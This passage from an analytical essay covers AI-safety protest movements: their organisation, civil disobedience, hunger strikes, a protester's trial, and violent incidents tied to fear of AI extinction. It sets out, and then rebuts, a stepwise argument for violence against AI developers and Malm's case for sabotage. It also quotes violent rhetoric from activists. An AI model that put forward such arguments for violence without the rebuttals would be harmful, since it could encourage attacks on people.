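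Far fewer people do the regular work. Early in 2026, PauseAI's British branch estimated that about 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and that perhaps 100 people would fairly reliably come to an event if asked. The French branch had just over 100 paying members. These are PauseAI's own figures, but an organisation trying to impress donors had little reason to understate them.

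PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 in total for its first three years. In June 2026 it warned that its money would run out in October, and said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. PauseAI has mostly depended on a few grants, while a church can take a weekly collection from people who would be there anyway.

Since December 2025, PauseAI's small paid staff has been led by Maxime Fournes, who worked in machine learning for about ten years. National groups choose their own campaigns but must adopt PauseAI's charter and code of conduct, and they use its name under a licence the central office can withdraw. XR had no such control when a handful of its members decided to stop trains at Canning Town. A licence can't prevent a foolish protest, but it lets PauseAI disown one quickly.

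PauseAI does not allow its members to use civil disobedience. It explains its role with a scheme by Bill Moyer, an American activist, who thought successful movements needed four kinds of people:

- citizens, who make the concern look normal
- reformers, who work inside institutions
- rebels, who defy the authorities
- change agents, who organise the public and win over the majority

PauseAI wants to be the change agent in Moyer's scheme. It holds marches to show politicians how many voters care, and it fears that a reputation for lawbreaking would drive away moderate supporters and give the industry an excuse to ignore it. It lists violent or illegal factions attaching themselves to its name among the things that could destroy it. PauseAI accepts Moyer's view that a movement also needs rebels, but it leaves civil disobedience to others.

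Much of PauseAI's work is ordinary lobbying. In August 2025 its British branch published a letter, signed by more than 60 politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and in December the branch helped arrange a debate in Parliament. Eight members attended a conference that PauseAI held at the European Parliament in February 2026. One of them, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. PauseAI now cites her response to argue that expert briefings are not enough and that somebody has to organise voters.

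### StopAI and the newer groups

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and founded StopAI in San Francisco because both wanted to use civil disobedience. StopAI demands a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence and on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Unlike a pause, the ban would stay in place even if researchers solved the safety problem. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut, and police have arrested several of them since 2024.

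StopAI is much more loosely organised than PauseAI. Its size is hard to judge because news reports describe its crowds but not its membership or finances. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that about 20 people attended a press conference in the summer of 2026, and that the group had struggled to win support in the city even though public anger about data centres and AI was growing.

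StopAI's leadership has changed a lot for such a small group. Reichstadter left in August 2025 during an internal dispute. That autumn the members elected Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who wanted to talk less about extinction because he thought people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Roger Hallam rejected this common view when he planned XR because he thought fear would motivate a useful minority. Kirchner broke with the group in November 2025 in a quarrel over nonviolence. Reichstadter was protesting alongside StopAI again a year later.

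Pull the Plug has the closest connection to the climate movement. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of XR, and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025. It calls for legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies may develop AI, a demand much like XR's third. The group pays more attention than PauseAI to the harm AI is already doing, though Lurken said in Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* that people didn't have to choose between present and future dangers. Its best-known protest so far was a march, and it has no record of mass arrest like XR's.

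Stop the AI Race, whose organisers include the filmmaker and former AI safety researcher Michaël Trazzi, presses the heads of AI companies to commit publicly to a pause. It seems mainly to organise protests. QuitGPT asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. This is the kind of refusal Gene Sharp recommended, because customers can withhold their money from a company. It is unclear how many people have cancelled or who runs the campaign day to day.

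Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among the many people who object to AI, such as striking screenwriters, neighbours of a planned data centre and researchers who fear extinction. Climate campaigners also quarrel, but they share the goal of stopping global warming. A better contract might satisfy a screenwriter, but it would do nothing for someone who fears extinction.

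### Two marches and a blockade

PauseAI and Pull the Plug jointly organised the London march in late February 2026 to bring some of these people together. They led it past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind around King's Cross. Transformer put the crowd at 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including people who came only to the meeting at the end. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

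The speakers and marchers had different complaints. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, while Rachael Kent, a lecturer in digital economy who had won a class action against Apple, gave a speech on corporate power that hardly mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators were angry that companies had used artists' work without permission, and one had spent six hours sewing a flag about it. Many people brought up the water that data centres use.

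The British branch of PauseAI has suggested that its protests are doubling in size about every seven months. The London march is weak evidence for this because, by the branch's own account, about half the marchers had come with Pull the Plug. The branch has also admitted that its counts are rough and that people shouldn't take the seven-month figure too seriously.

In March, nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. They wanted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to commit publicly to pausing AI development. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports that the crowd included former technology workers and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT. Trazzi called it the biggest American AI safety protest up to then.

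Protesters targeted Anthropic again on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading in New York, with two protests outside its San Francisco headquarters. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* describes a legal rally against recursive self-improvement, where former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI joined local residents. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI because he worried about where the technology was heading, told the crowd that companies planned to automate the whole process of AI research. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, was also there.

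At noon, members of StopAI sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested four of them, including Reichstadter, at the request of the building's owner. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, puts the total crowd at more than 100, though most had left before the arrests. Those who stayed chanted "Stop AI!" as officers dragged one protester away. The four were to receive a ticket and a court date instead of spending the night in jail.

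Holding two separate protests let people who couldn't risk arrest make their point and go home, and let the former employees avoid responsibility for the blockade. But it also left StopAI with a small crowd when its members most needed company. More people had marched in March, but that was on a weekend, whereas the November protests were on a weekday after days of heavy rain.

StopAI's protesters had an unusual advantage because they could quote Anthropic's own warning, in documents it published for investors, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic can answer that a firm may admit a danger and still believe it will handle that danger better than its rivals would. Quoting the warning doesn't show that this belief is wrong, which the protesters have to do to persuade outsiders.

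### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Wynd Kaufmyn is a retired teacher from Berkeley who taught at the City College of San Francisco and organised its staff. She was 69 when she went to jail for StopAI, and had already spent short periods in jail over several decades of protest about nuclear weapons, Nicaragua, Western Sahara and Palestine.

On 22 February 2025, Kaufmyn and other StopAI members went to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* gives the prosecutors' account of what followed. The activists padlocked a chain across the front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the activists they could continue protesting on the public pavement a short distance away. They refused, and police arrested Kaufmyn.

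The District Attorney charged her with four misdemeanours: trespassing, unlawful assembly, obstructing a business, and failing to disperse from the scene of a riot. "Riot" is the legal term, and nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that anyone was violent. StopAI looked forward to the trial because it wanted a jury of ordinary people to consider whether AI might cause human extinction. In November 2025, an investigator for the public defender walked onstage while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was speaking and subpoenaed him to testify, which StopAI boasted about online.

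Kaufmyn pleaded not guilty and relied on the necessity defence, the argument that breaking the law was necessary to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known researchers in AI, testified for her. He argued that companies should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees before they continue developing more capable systems. In June 2026 the jury rejected her defence and found her guilty on all four counts.

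The necessity defence was always going to be difficult, because a defendant in California has to show, among other things, that she acted in an emergency and had no adequate legal alternative. Russell could tell the jury that the danger was real, but hardly that a padlock on one door would reduce it, and the police had offered Kaufmyn a legal alternative a few steps away. The British jury that acquitted three Christians over the Shadwell train protest applied different law and had a statement, agreed by both sides, that climate change threatened civilisation. Prosecutors have had no reason to agree to a similar statement about AI.

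The verdict surprised Kaufmyn because of Russell's evidence, and she said it had made her "disappointed in humans". She said she felt a wave of grief that her fellow citizens hadn't understood the danger. She began to feel vindicated later that summer, when more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies signed a letter warning that AI might advance beyond people's ability to control it.

The judge, Michael Begert, dismissed the charge of obstructing a business. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF that he did so "because of first amendment issues". Several later reports list this count among her convictions, apparently following the District Attorney's office. Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail on the other three counts, but the credit prisoners earn reduced the time she had to serve to seven days. He also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off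 with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order.

Brooke Jenkins, the District Attorney, welcomed the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Chaining an office door can be dangerous in a fire, so her case was stronger than it would have been against people who only sat on the steps. But she spoke as if only the protesters could endanger public safety, which Kaufmyn disputed. Russell thought it less reasonable to let private companies create such large risks for their own profit.

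Kaufmyn turned herself in on Friday 14 August. Supporters gathered outside the courthouse and called for her release as sheriff's deputies handcuffed her, according to NDTV, citing the Guardian. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said she could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Kaufmyn played this down because her sentence was so short. The comparison also fails because Kaufmyn, unlike Parks, does not object to the law she broke. Her protest is still easier to understand than a blocked motorway, because the chain was on OpenAI's own door.

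By the time Kaufmyn was sentenced, StopAI had begun protesting at City Hall, reasoning that legislators would have to be the ones to stop the AI companies. Kaufmyn was especially hopeful about Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from college.

### Hunger strikes

Fasting on a public pavement is normally legal, so the hunger strikes outside AI companies were not civil disobedience, though they were harder on the participants than most arrests would have been.

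Reichstadter, then 45, began the first of these hunger strikes at the start of September 2025. He sat on a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters, beside a chalkboard showing the number of days he had fasted, and took only vitamins and electrolytes. In a letter to Amodei, he asked the company to stop developing frontier AI, the most advanced kind. In 2022 he had fasted for two weeks in Miami over climate change, and that summer he had spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

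Trazzi began his own hunger strike a few days later outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, to say publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. He told Dazed that he had looked for a demand that would help the world and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped in the second week of September, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. Sheremet continued for a while, but the London strike ended before Reichstadter's, which lasted 30 days.

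None of the strikers got what he asked for. Morgan writes that neither company responded, though Trazzi said that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter. Some people who shared the strikers' fears thought the tactic was a mistake. They argued that a hunger strike works when the target must either give in or look like a villain for refusing, and that a few outsiders couldn't put a large company in that position. Trazzi replied that his demand was reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about safety. Although only three people took part, the strikes got a lot of press coverage.

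Elliot Callender, who is 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the arrests there. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), he listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them came true:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic ends all AI research and training, and spends at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
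- Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI development.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement in the United States.
- He finds a better use for his time, such as work on improving human cognition.
- Somebody produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.
- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- His health falls below limits he has set in advance.

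Gandhi would have had reservations about this list. He thought a faster should appeal to someone he had a bond with and should not be attached to success. Trazzi came fairly close to meeting the first condition, because he had worked in AI safety and asked Hassabis for something Hassabis might already have half believed in. Callender was frank about using pressure. He told his followers that having to go 40 days or more would be "bad press for Anthropic", a remark quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. He also left open the possibility that another project would be a better use of his time, the sort of calculation that Durkheim's idea of the sacred rules out. Still, his health limits are sensible, and a movement of 22-year-olds should not copy Gandhi's willingness to die.

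A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four days. Davis (2026) received no immediate comment from Anthropic for *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Callender was on his tenth day on 2 December. Callender said he would take the same demand for a warning to OpenAI next.

### Rituals and mutual support

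StopAI's colours are red and black, and Kaufmyn wore a black coat, a red dress and red sandals to announce her sentence. The group's members used to chant "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". In London, a compère asked marchers whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, their data and their children, and they called out their answers. These are ordinary protest practices that help to mark people out as a group. But the chants are new and the crowds change, so nobody has the advantage of knowing the words since childhood, as hymn-singers do.

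Boards that count the days of a hunger strike show passers-by and employees a new number each day, which turns one person's hunger into a public event they can follow. Callender's board stood next to a sign with a request for Anthropic to stop doing a "Really Stupid Idea", a joke on the initials RSI (recursive self-improvement).

On 26 November, his fourth day, Callender and several supporters held a Thanksgiving dinner with empty plates at a table outside Anthropic's headquarters. Of the AI groups' actions so far, this one best fits Collins's account of ritual. The participants were physically together, they focused on the same thing, and every American watching knew what should have been on the plates. The dinner drew on an existing holiday, as Christian Climate Action did at Easter and XR Jews did at Passover, but Thanksgiving requires no particular religion. However, only a handful of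 people took part, and it happened only once.

The London march ended with an assembly where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups and the organisers encouraged polite disagreement. The assembly shows XR's influence, which came through Pull the Plug. PauseAI says that people who had come because of present-day harms arrived at its demand for a pause on their own. They may have, but PauseAI had helped organise the event, and the participants were not a random sample of the public, since they had just spent an afternoon marching behind placards calling for a pause.

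PauseAI's training weekends, which it calls PauseCons, have probably done the most to hold people together. About 60 volunteers came to the first, in London in June 2025, and about 80 from 15 countries came to another in Brussels in February 2026. They practised public speaking and lobbying, handed out leaflets, held a protest and argued about strategy. Trainers at Seabrook and in ACT UP also had people rehearse being arrested, which PauseAI's volunteers don't need to do. People went home from PauseAI's weekends and did more, which is not clearly true of XR's grief workshop in York. Within weeks of the Brussels weekend, some of the volunteers had founded a Belgian branch and another had become a full-time organiser in Germany. PauseAI reports these results itself, though new branches are fairly easy to check.

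There is less evidence on how members look after one another. Supporters turned up when Kaufmyn went to jail, and Reichstadter had a call scheduled with Trazzi in London on the day he learned that Trazzi had stopped fasting. PauseAI's British branch holds social events because it thinks they keep people involved for months or years. Nobody seems to have studied these groups from the inside, as Gould did with ACT UP and Seagrave did with XR, so it is hard to know who drives an arrested member home or helps with her fines. The hardship has been small so far. Kaufmyn was retired, had a lawyer and had been to jail before, and she was away from home for one week.

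## What keeps people who fear extinction committed to nonviolence?

Many members of the AI protest groups believe that AI may soon kill everyone they know, yet nearly all of them stay peaceful. Pho points to a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. The gap looks odd because there is a short argument for closing it:

1. Advanced AI will probably kill everyone within a few years unless somebody stops it.
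2. Lawful protest and civil disobedience won't stop it in time.
3. Attacking the people who build it, or their buildings, might.
4. It is right to harm a few people in order to save everyone else.

Fear of punishment won't deter someone who accepts all four steps, because a person who expects to die soon has little to lose by going to prison. StopAI co-founder Sam Kirchner used this reasoning to defend civil disobedience in a 2024 podcast, saying that criminal records didn't matter if everyone was going to be dead soon (quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*). The same belief also makes it easier to risk arrest for something much worse than blocking a door.

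### Three answers

The moral answer rejects the fourth step. People who hold nonviolence as a principle, as Gandhi did, think no result justifies killing. But most people aren't pacifists, and think the police may shoot a man about to set off a bomb in a crowd. Some protesters describe AI companies in similar terms. In Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, the AI researcher David Krueger says the companies have "put a gun to all of our heads". Krueger was urging people to take nonviolent action, but most people believe they may use force against a gunman.

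Someone who isn't a pacifist can reply that force is justified in defense of others only if the threat is immediate, force is likely to end it, and nothing milder is available. Force against the bomber meets these conditions, but force against an engineer working on a system that might become dangerous in a few years does not, especially if she believes she is making it safer. Killing her also wouldn't end the threat, because her employer would hire a replacement. For most people, then, whether violence is justified depends partly on whether it would work.

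The strategic reason for nonviolence is that violence wouldn't work. Several companies in more than one country are building similar systems, so an attack on one would leave the others running. The protesters want laws and a treaty, which need public support, and governments rarely grant demands in response to a firebombing. Violence would also let the industry treat every critic as a threat.

This answer faces the same objection that Gandhi's followers raise against Sharp, that it may not keep people nonviolent once the tactic seems to be failing. But even if peaceful protest has only a small chance of success, violence may have a smaller one. Violence can also hurt the chances of everyone still trying to persuade voters, so an activist who despairs and thinks she has nothing left to lose could still harm other activists' efforts.

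A third reason for nonviolence is that the forecast may be wrong. According to Techdirt, StopAI's original website warned of doom from any AI model trained with more than 10²³ calculations. Companies have since trained dozens of models with at least a hundred times as many, and the group has dropped the claim. Surviving those models doesn't prove that they posed no risk, but it should make people less confident about the next threshold. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, a peaceful protester will have wasted her time and perhaps spent a week in jail, but someone who killed to prevent extinction can't undo the killing.

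Any argument for violence based on a small risk of extinction has to account for uncertainty about the attack itself. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which might seem to justify almost anything, but an attack could just as easily raise the risk by driving development into secrecy. The harm to the victim is much more certain than the benefit to anyone else. And if thousands of people share a fear and one of them concludes that he must kill, he is more likely to have made a mistake than to have noticed something the others missed.

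Together, these answers seem strong enough to defeat the argument for violence. But two of them require weighing probabilities calmly, which frightened and exhausted people do badly. This is a good reason to settle the question in advance. An activist can treat nonviolence as a promise to the group, much as Gandhi's followers took vows, so that she doesn't have to work out the answer again when she is least able to.

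### Property instead of people

Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, defends a position between sit-ins and attacks on people. His *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), which contains no instructions despite its title, is about climate change. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Decades of peaceful protest haven't stopped companies from investing in fossil fuels.
2. Movements that people remember as peaceful often had a wing that wasn't. The suffragettes burned empty buildings, and Egyptian crowds burned police stations in the revolution of 2011.
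3. Destroying a machine is much less serious than hurting a person, particularly when the machine helps to kill people.
4. So activists should sabotage new fossil-fuel equipment, taking care not to injure anyone, until investors are frightened off or states ban it.

Malm's history shows that some successful movements damaged property, but not that the damage helped. The evidence is mixed on the radical flank effect, the effect of a movement's radicals on support for its moderates. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that radical tactics by one group increased support for a moderate one. In a 2015 study of real campaigns, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that an armed group alongside a nonviolent movement brought no general advantage and tended to reduce participation.

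Saboteurs also can't always avoid injuring people, as when a Palestine Action raid left a police officer with a broken spine. They usually have to work in secret, so nobody outside their small circle can train them or tell them to stop. Plowshares activists avoid some of these problems by acting openly, but they go to prison for it, and Malm wants sabotage on a scale that would need far more volunteers.

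The argument is even weaker for AI. Warming depends on total emissions, so each machine that stops burning oil helps a little. The danger the AI protesters fear could come from whichever company first builds a powerful enough system, and sabotaging a cautious company might put a reckless one ahead. Sabotage also makes governments less willing to listen to people asking for a treaty, which undermines the reply Malm's defenders could make, that any delay gives more time to negotiate one.

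### Sam Kirchner

Kirchner, a 27-year-old former electrical technician, had publicly committed himself to nonviolence many times. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that during the blockade of OpenAI in February 2025, he used a bullhorn to invite onlookers to join "this act of civil disobedience". The account of what happened that November comes mostly from his colleagues, because reporters couldn't reach him.

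On Sunday 16 November, StopAI's organisers met to plan a demonstration. Kirchner disagreed with the others about the wording of a message and left, saying he would go ahead alone. Matthew Hall, the group's newly elected leader, says Kirchner came to him that evening and demanded access to StopAI's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner allegedly punched him several times in the head. Wynd Kaufmyn, who hadn't seen the alleged assault, went to hospital with Hall.

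Hall says Kirchner was apologetic the next day but frustrated by the movement's slow progress. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed* repeats Hall's report that Kirchner said the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members called the police, apparently without result. By StopAI's account, Kirchner accepted responsibility for the assault and agreed to acknowledge it publicly. The group expelled him and kept him away from its funds, but stayed in contact with him until Thursday evening and didn't think he was an immediate threat.

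Before dawn on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of StopAI. He was due in court that day over the group's blockades, and when he didn't appear, a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members found his West Oakland flat unlocked and empty, with his laptop and phone still inside. They warned the police and the major AI companies that he might be dangerous.

According to the police, callers that day said Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors and to take off their badges when they left, although its security team saw no sign of an attack under way. The next day StopAI publicly named Kirchner and disavowed him. It also told him that, as far as it knew, he hadn't "crossed a line you can't come back from". Some people in AI safety thought this message was far too gentle.

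Police later warned that Kirchner could be armed. His friends were more afraid that he would harm himself. Nobody has publicly linked him to any attack since. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, said in the summer of 2026 that his whereabouts were still unknown.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It started a small fire at the gate, which went out before firefighters arrived. Within an hour, according to prosecutors, a man was hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatening to burn the building down and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt in either incident. Tech Digest's *Man charged with attempted murder after attack on OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) reports that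 police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and found a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document attacking AI.

The document named AI executives and warned of "our impending extinction". The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco* quotes the document's writer as saying that, since he advocates killing, he must "lead by example" and show that he is sincere. People who commit civil disobedience often give much the same reason for accepting arrest, but they alone bear the consequences of proving their sincerity.

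Moreno-Gama had some contact with the two best-known protest groups, PauseAI and StopAI. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that he had joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said that none contained an explicit call to violence, though one from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined StopAI's public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there several months before the attack. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. No public evidence shows that either group knew of a plan or helped with one.

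San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* puts the possible state sentence at 19 years to life. He also faces up to 20 years on federal charges over the device. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a mentally ill man to please a billionaire. Jenkins answered that the attack was targeted and that she would have done the same for any victim.

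Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May (Associated Press, 2026). Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator, but the call is weak evidence of a plot. At a hearing on 8 July, a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Ward said her client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the incident and was now receiving treatment. As of the July hearing, none of the charges had gone to trial.

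### Does talk of extinction cause violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has followed both groups for years, thinks the warning signs were obvious. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people looking for purpose, even when nobody calls for violence. City Journal argues that StopAI's ideology gave Kirchner's fixation a moral rationale, though it credits the group with alerting the police. Émile Torres, a philosopher who knew Kirchner, told The Atlantic that people with an apocalyptic mindset can sincerely commit to nonviolence and still drift towards thinking any measure might be justified.

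Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said that connecting her group with the attack was a smear and that the group's position on violence had always been clear. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's five co-leaders, said that peaceful organising mattered more than ever because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, largely supports them. He warned Goldman against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology, and said that ignoring their concerns can breed the resentment that leads to violence.

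Neither side can prove much from the cases of two young men, one with a psychiatric diagnosis and the other missing. Violence over AI clearly doesn't require talk of extinction. In the same month as the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at a politician's house in Indianapolis and left a note reading "no data centres". And a disturbed person acting on a warning doesn't show that the warning is false. If AI might kill everyone, people have to be able to say so, and the heads of the AI companies have said it too.

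Weiss-Blatt has a better case against some of the language StopAI used. According to Techdirt, the group accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder" of everyone on earth. In September 2024 Guido Reichstadter, its other co-founder, wrote that if people treated AI developers in proportion to the danger they posed, many "would have a bullet put through their head". Calling developers murderers suggests that violence against them is justified, which does not follow from a forecast that their technology may kill everyone. StopAI could drop the accusation without softening its forecast.

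### Chauri Chaura

Gandhi faced a similar problem on a much larger scale in February 1922. His non-cooperation movement had spread across India, and he was about to begin a campaign of refusing taxes in Bardoli, a district in the west. On 4 February, police at Chauri Chaura, a small town hundreds of miles away, fired on a crowd of protesters and killed several. The crowd drove the police back into their station and set it on fire, killing at least 22 policemen.

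Gandhi called off the Bardoli campaign and persuaded the leaders of the Indian National Congress to suspend mass civil disobedience nationwide. He fasted for five days as penance. He hadn't ordered the killings, but he thought they showed people weren't ready, and he had already postponed the campaign once because of riots in Bombay.

Many of Gandhi's colleagues were furious that he had called off the campaign over the killings. Jawaharlal Nehru, who was in prison at the time, asked whether a mob in one remote village should be able to stop a national movement. If so, he argued, the government could end any campaign by provoking a riot, and nonviolence would always fail. His objection is strong. The British arrested Gandhi a month later, and the country had no comparable campaign until 1930. But a leader who carries on after such killings teaches his followers that he will relax the rule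 against violence when keeping it would hurt the campaign. When Gandhi began the Salt March, most of his followers had reason to believe he meant what he said about nonviolence.

Gandhi could stop the campaign because the Congress had given him sole authority over it two months earlier, and because people revered him. The AI groups have no comparable leader. PauseAI's central office could call off its own protests and withdraw its name from a branch that refused. StopAI's co-leaders could cancel a blockade, but a few members with a chain and a padlock could hold one anyway. The Canning Town action showed that even a large majority of XR members could not stop a handful of people from acting.

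A leaderless group would have to decide in advance what would make it stop protesting and who would announce the decision, and it might still choose to carry on. StopAI kept protesting after Kirchner's disappearance, and if Sizemore is right that peaceful protest keeps people from violence, suspending it could have made violence more likely. Gandhi could send his followers home to spin cotton and run schools, work he considered as important as protest, but an AI activist who goes home may sit alone reading about extinction.

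### What written rules can't do

Under PauseAI's eight-point code, protesters promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law, treat opponents and the police with respect, and report anyone who breaks the code. The last point, "Action over doom", is to concentrate on solutions so that the mood stays hopeful. PauseAI also counts damage to property as violence. Its American sister organisation checks protesters' signs and rejects any with imagery, such as blood, that someone could read as a threat.

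A second code covers all of PauseAI's events and online spaces. It provides a safeguarding contact and a range of penalties, from an informal chat to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. It also requires an independent contact for members' complaints about leaders, but lists that person as "to be confirmed".

StopAI permits lawbreaking, so it can't use the law as its limit. It has to ask members to chain a door shut but go no further, which takes more judgement than obeying the police. Its current leaders say they are committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". Including statements matters because StopAI's account once called the head of an online forum about AI risk a "pro-extinction murderer". PauseAI's and XR's codes would both have forbidden that.

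Strict rules may also push risky people elsewhere. Elmore told Goldman that she had kicked Kirchner and Reichstadter out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. This protected PauseAI, but her rules didn't apply in StopAI. StopAI had a similar problem when Moreno-Gama asked its forum about violence. The ban was far better than letting people discuss killing, but it also meant that nobody on the forum heard from him again. A moderator could have enforced the rule and then asked him privately why he wanted to know.

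Kirchner had helped write StopAI's case for nonviolence and had repeated it in public, so he knew the rules as well as anyone. Training like ACT UP's might have helped with a confrontation at a door, but it is less clear that it would have helped in a quarrel with a friend over money. A small team whose members see one another every week is more likely to notice when someone has stopped sleeping or begun to talk only about death. StopAI was small enough for this, and people did notice. One member had urged Kirchner to calm down and take a breath, for the good of the group.

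A group that notices a member in despair also needs somebody whose job is to stay with him, take him off the front line without disgracing him, and get him to a doctor if he needs one. Courthouse News quotes Ward saying that Moreno-Gama had started seeing a psychiatrist two months before the attack, so professional help doesn't always work in time. PauseAI's second code includes a promise of support for people harmed by someone else's misconduct, but nothing comparable for a member who is becoming dangerous to himself or others.

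StopAI had to expel Kirchner after Hall accused him of assault, since it could hardly ask Hall to keep meeting him. But the expulsion also separated him from the people most likely to talk him out of violence. When Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026, she used the livestream of her press conference to ask Kirchner to get in touch, telling him, "We're worried about you."

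## What could AI protest groups borrow, and what do they lack?

StopAI could quickly copy some of ACT UP's methods. A small group of friends can agree on who will stay out of jail and keep a list of the medicines that jailed members need. ACT UP's authority is much harder to copy because it came from members who were ill.

### Patients and forecasters

When people with AIDS lay down outside the FDA, officials could argue that a drug was too dangerous to release, but they couldn't deny that the patients were dying. AI protesters believe that everyone is in danger, themselves included, but doubters can point out that the protesters seem unharmed.

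Guido Reichstadter thinks the AI companies are already in the wrong, whether or not anyone has died. Futurism quotes him saying that none of them has a right to be "consciously endangering my life, my family's life". This is a respectable argument, since people can object to a neighbour storing explosives in his cellar before anything blows up. But they have to show that the explosives are there, and protesters likewise have to show that the companies are creating a real danger.

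Extinction would also affect everybody equally, so a protester has no more standing to speak about it than the engineers she is protesting against. Someone with a fatal illness may even oppose the protesters because she hopes AI will find a cure in time. Like ACT UP's members, she would be asking for faster progress at her own risk. AI groups have therefore looked for authority among people who have built the technology and people it has already harmed.

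### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post received more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

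Coxon was an unlikely campaigner. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes a Cambridge graduate with two International Mathematical Olympiad medals who tried commodity trading before joining OpenAI in 2023. In London he had mixed with rationalists, a largely online community that prizes careful reasoning and has worried about AI for years. A friend once tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it might be dangerous, but he continued, assuming that governments would slow AI development if necessary.

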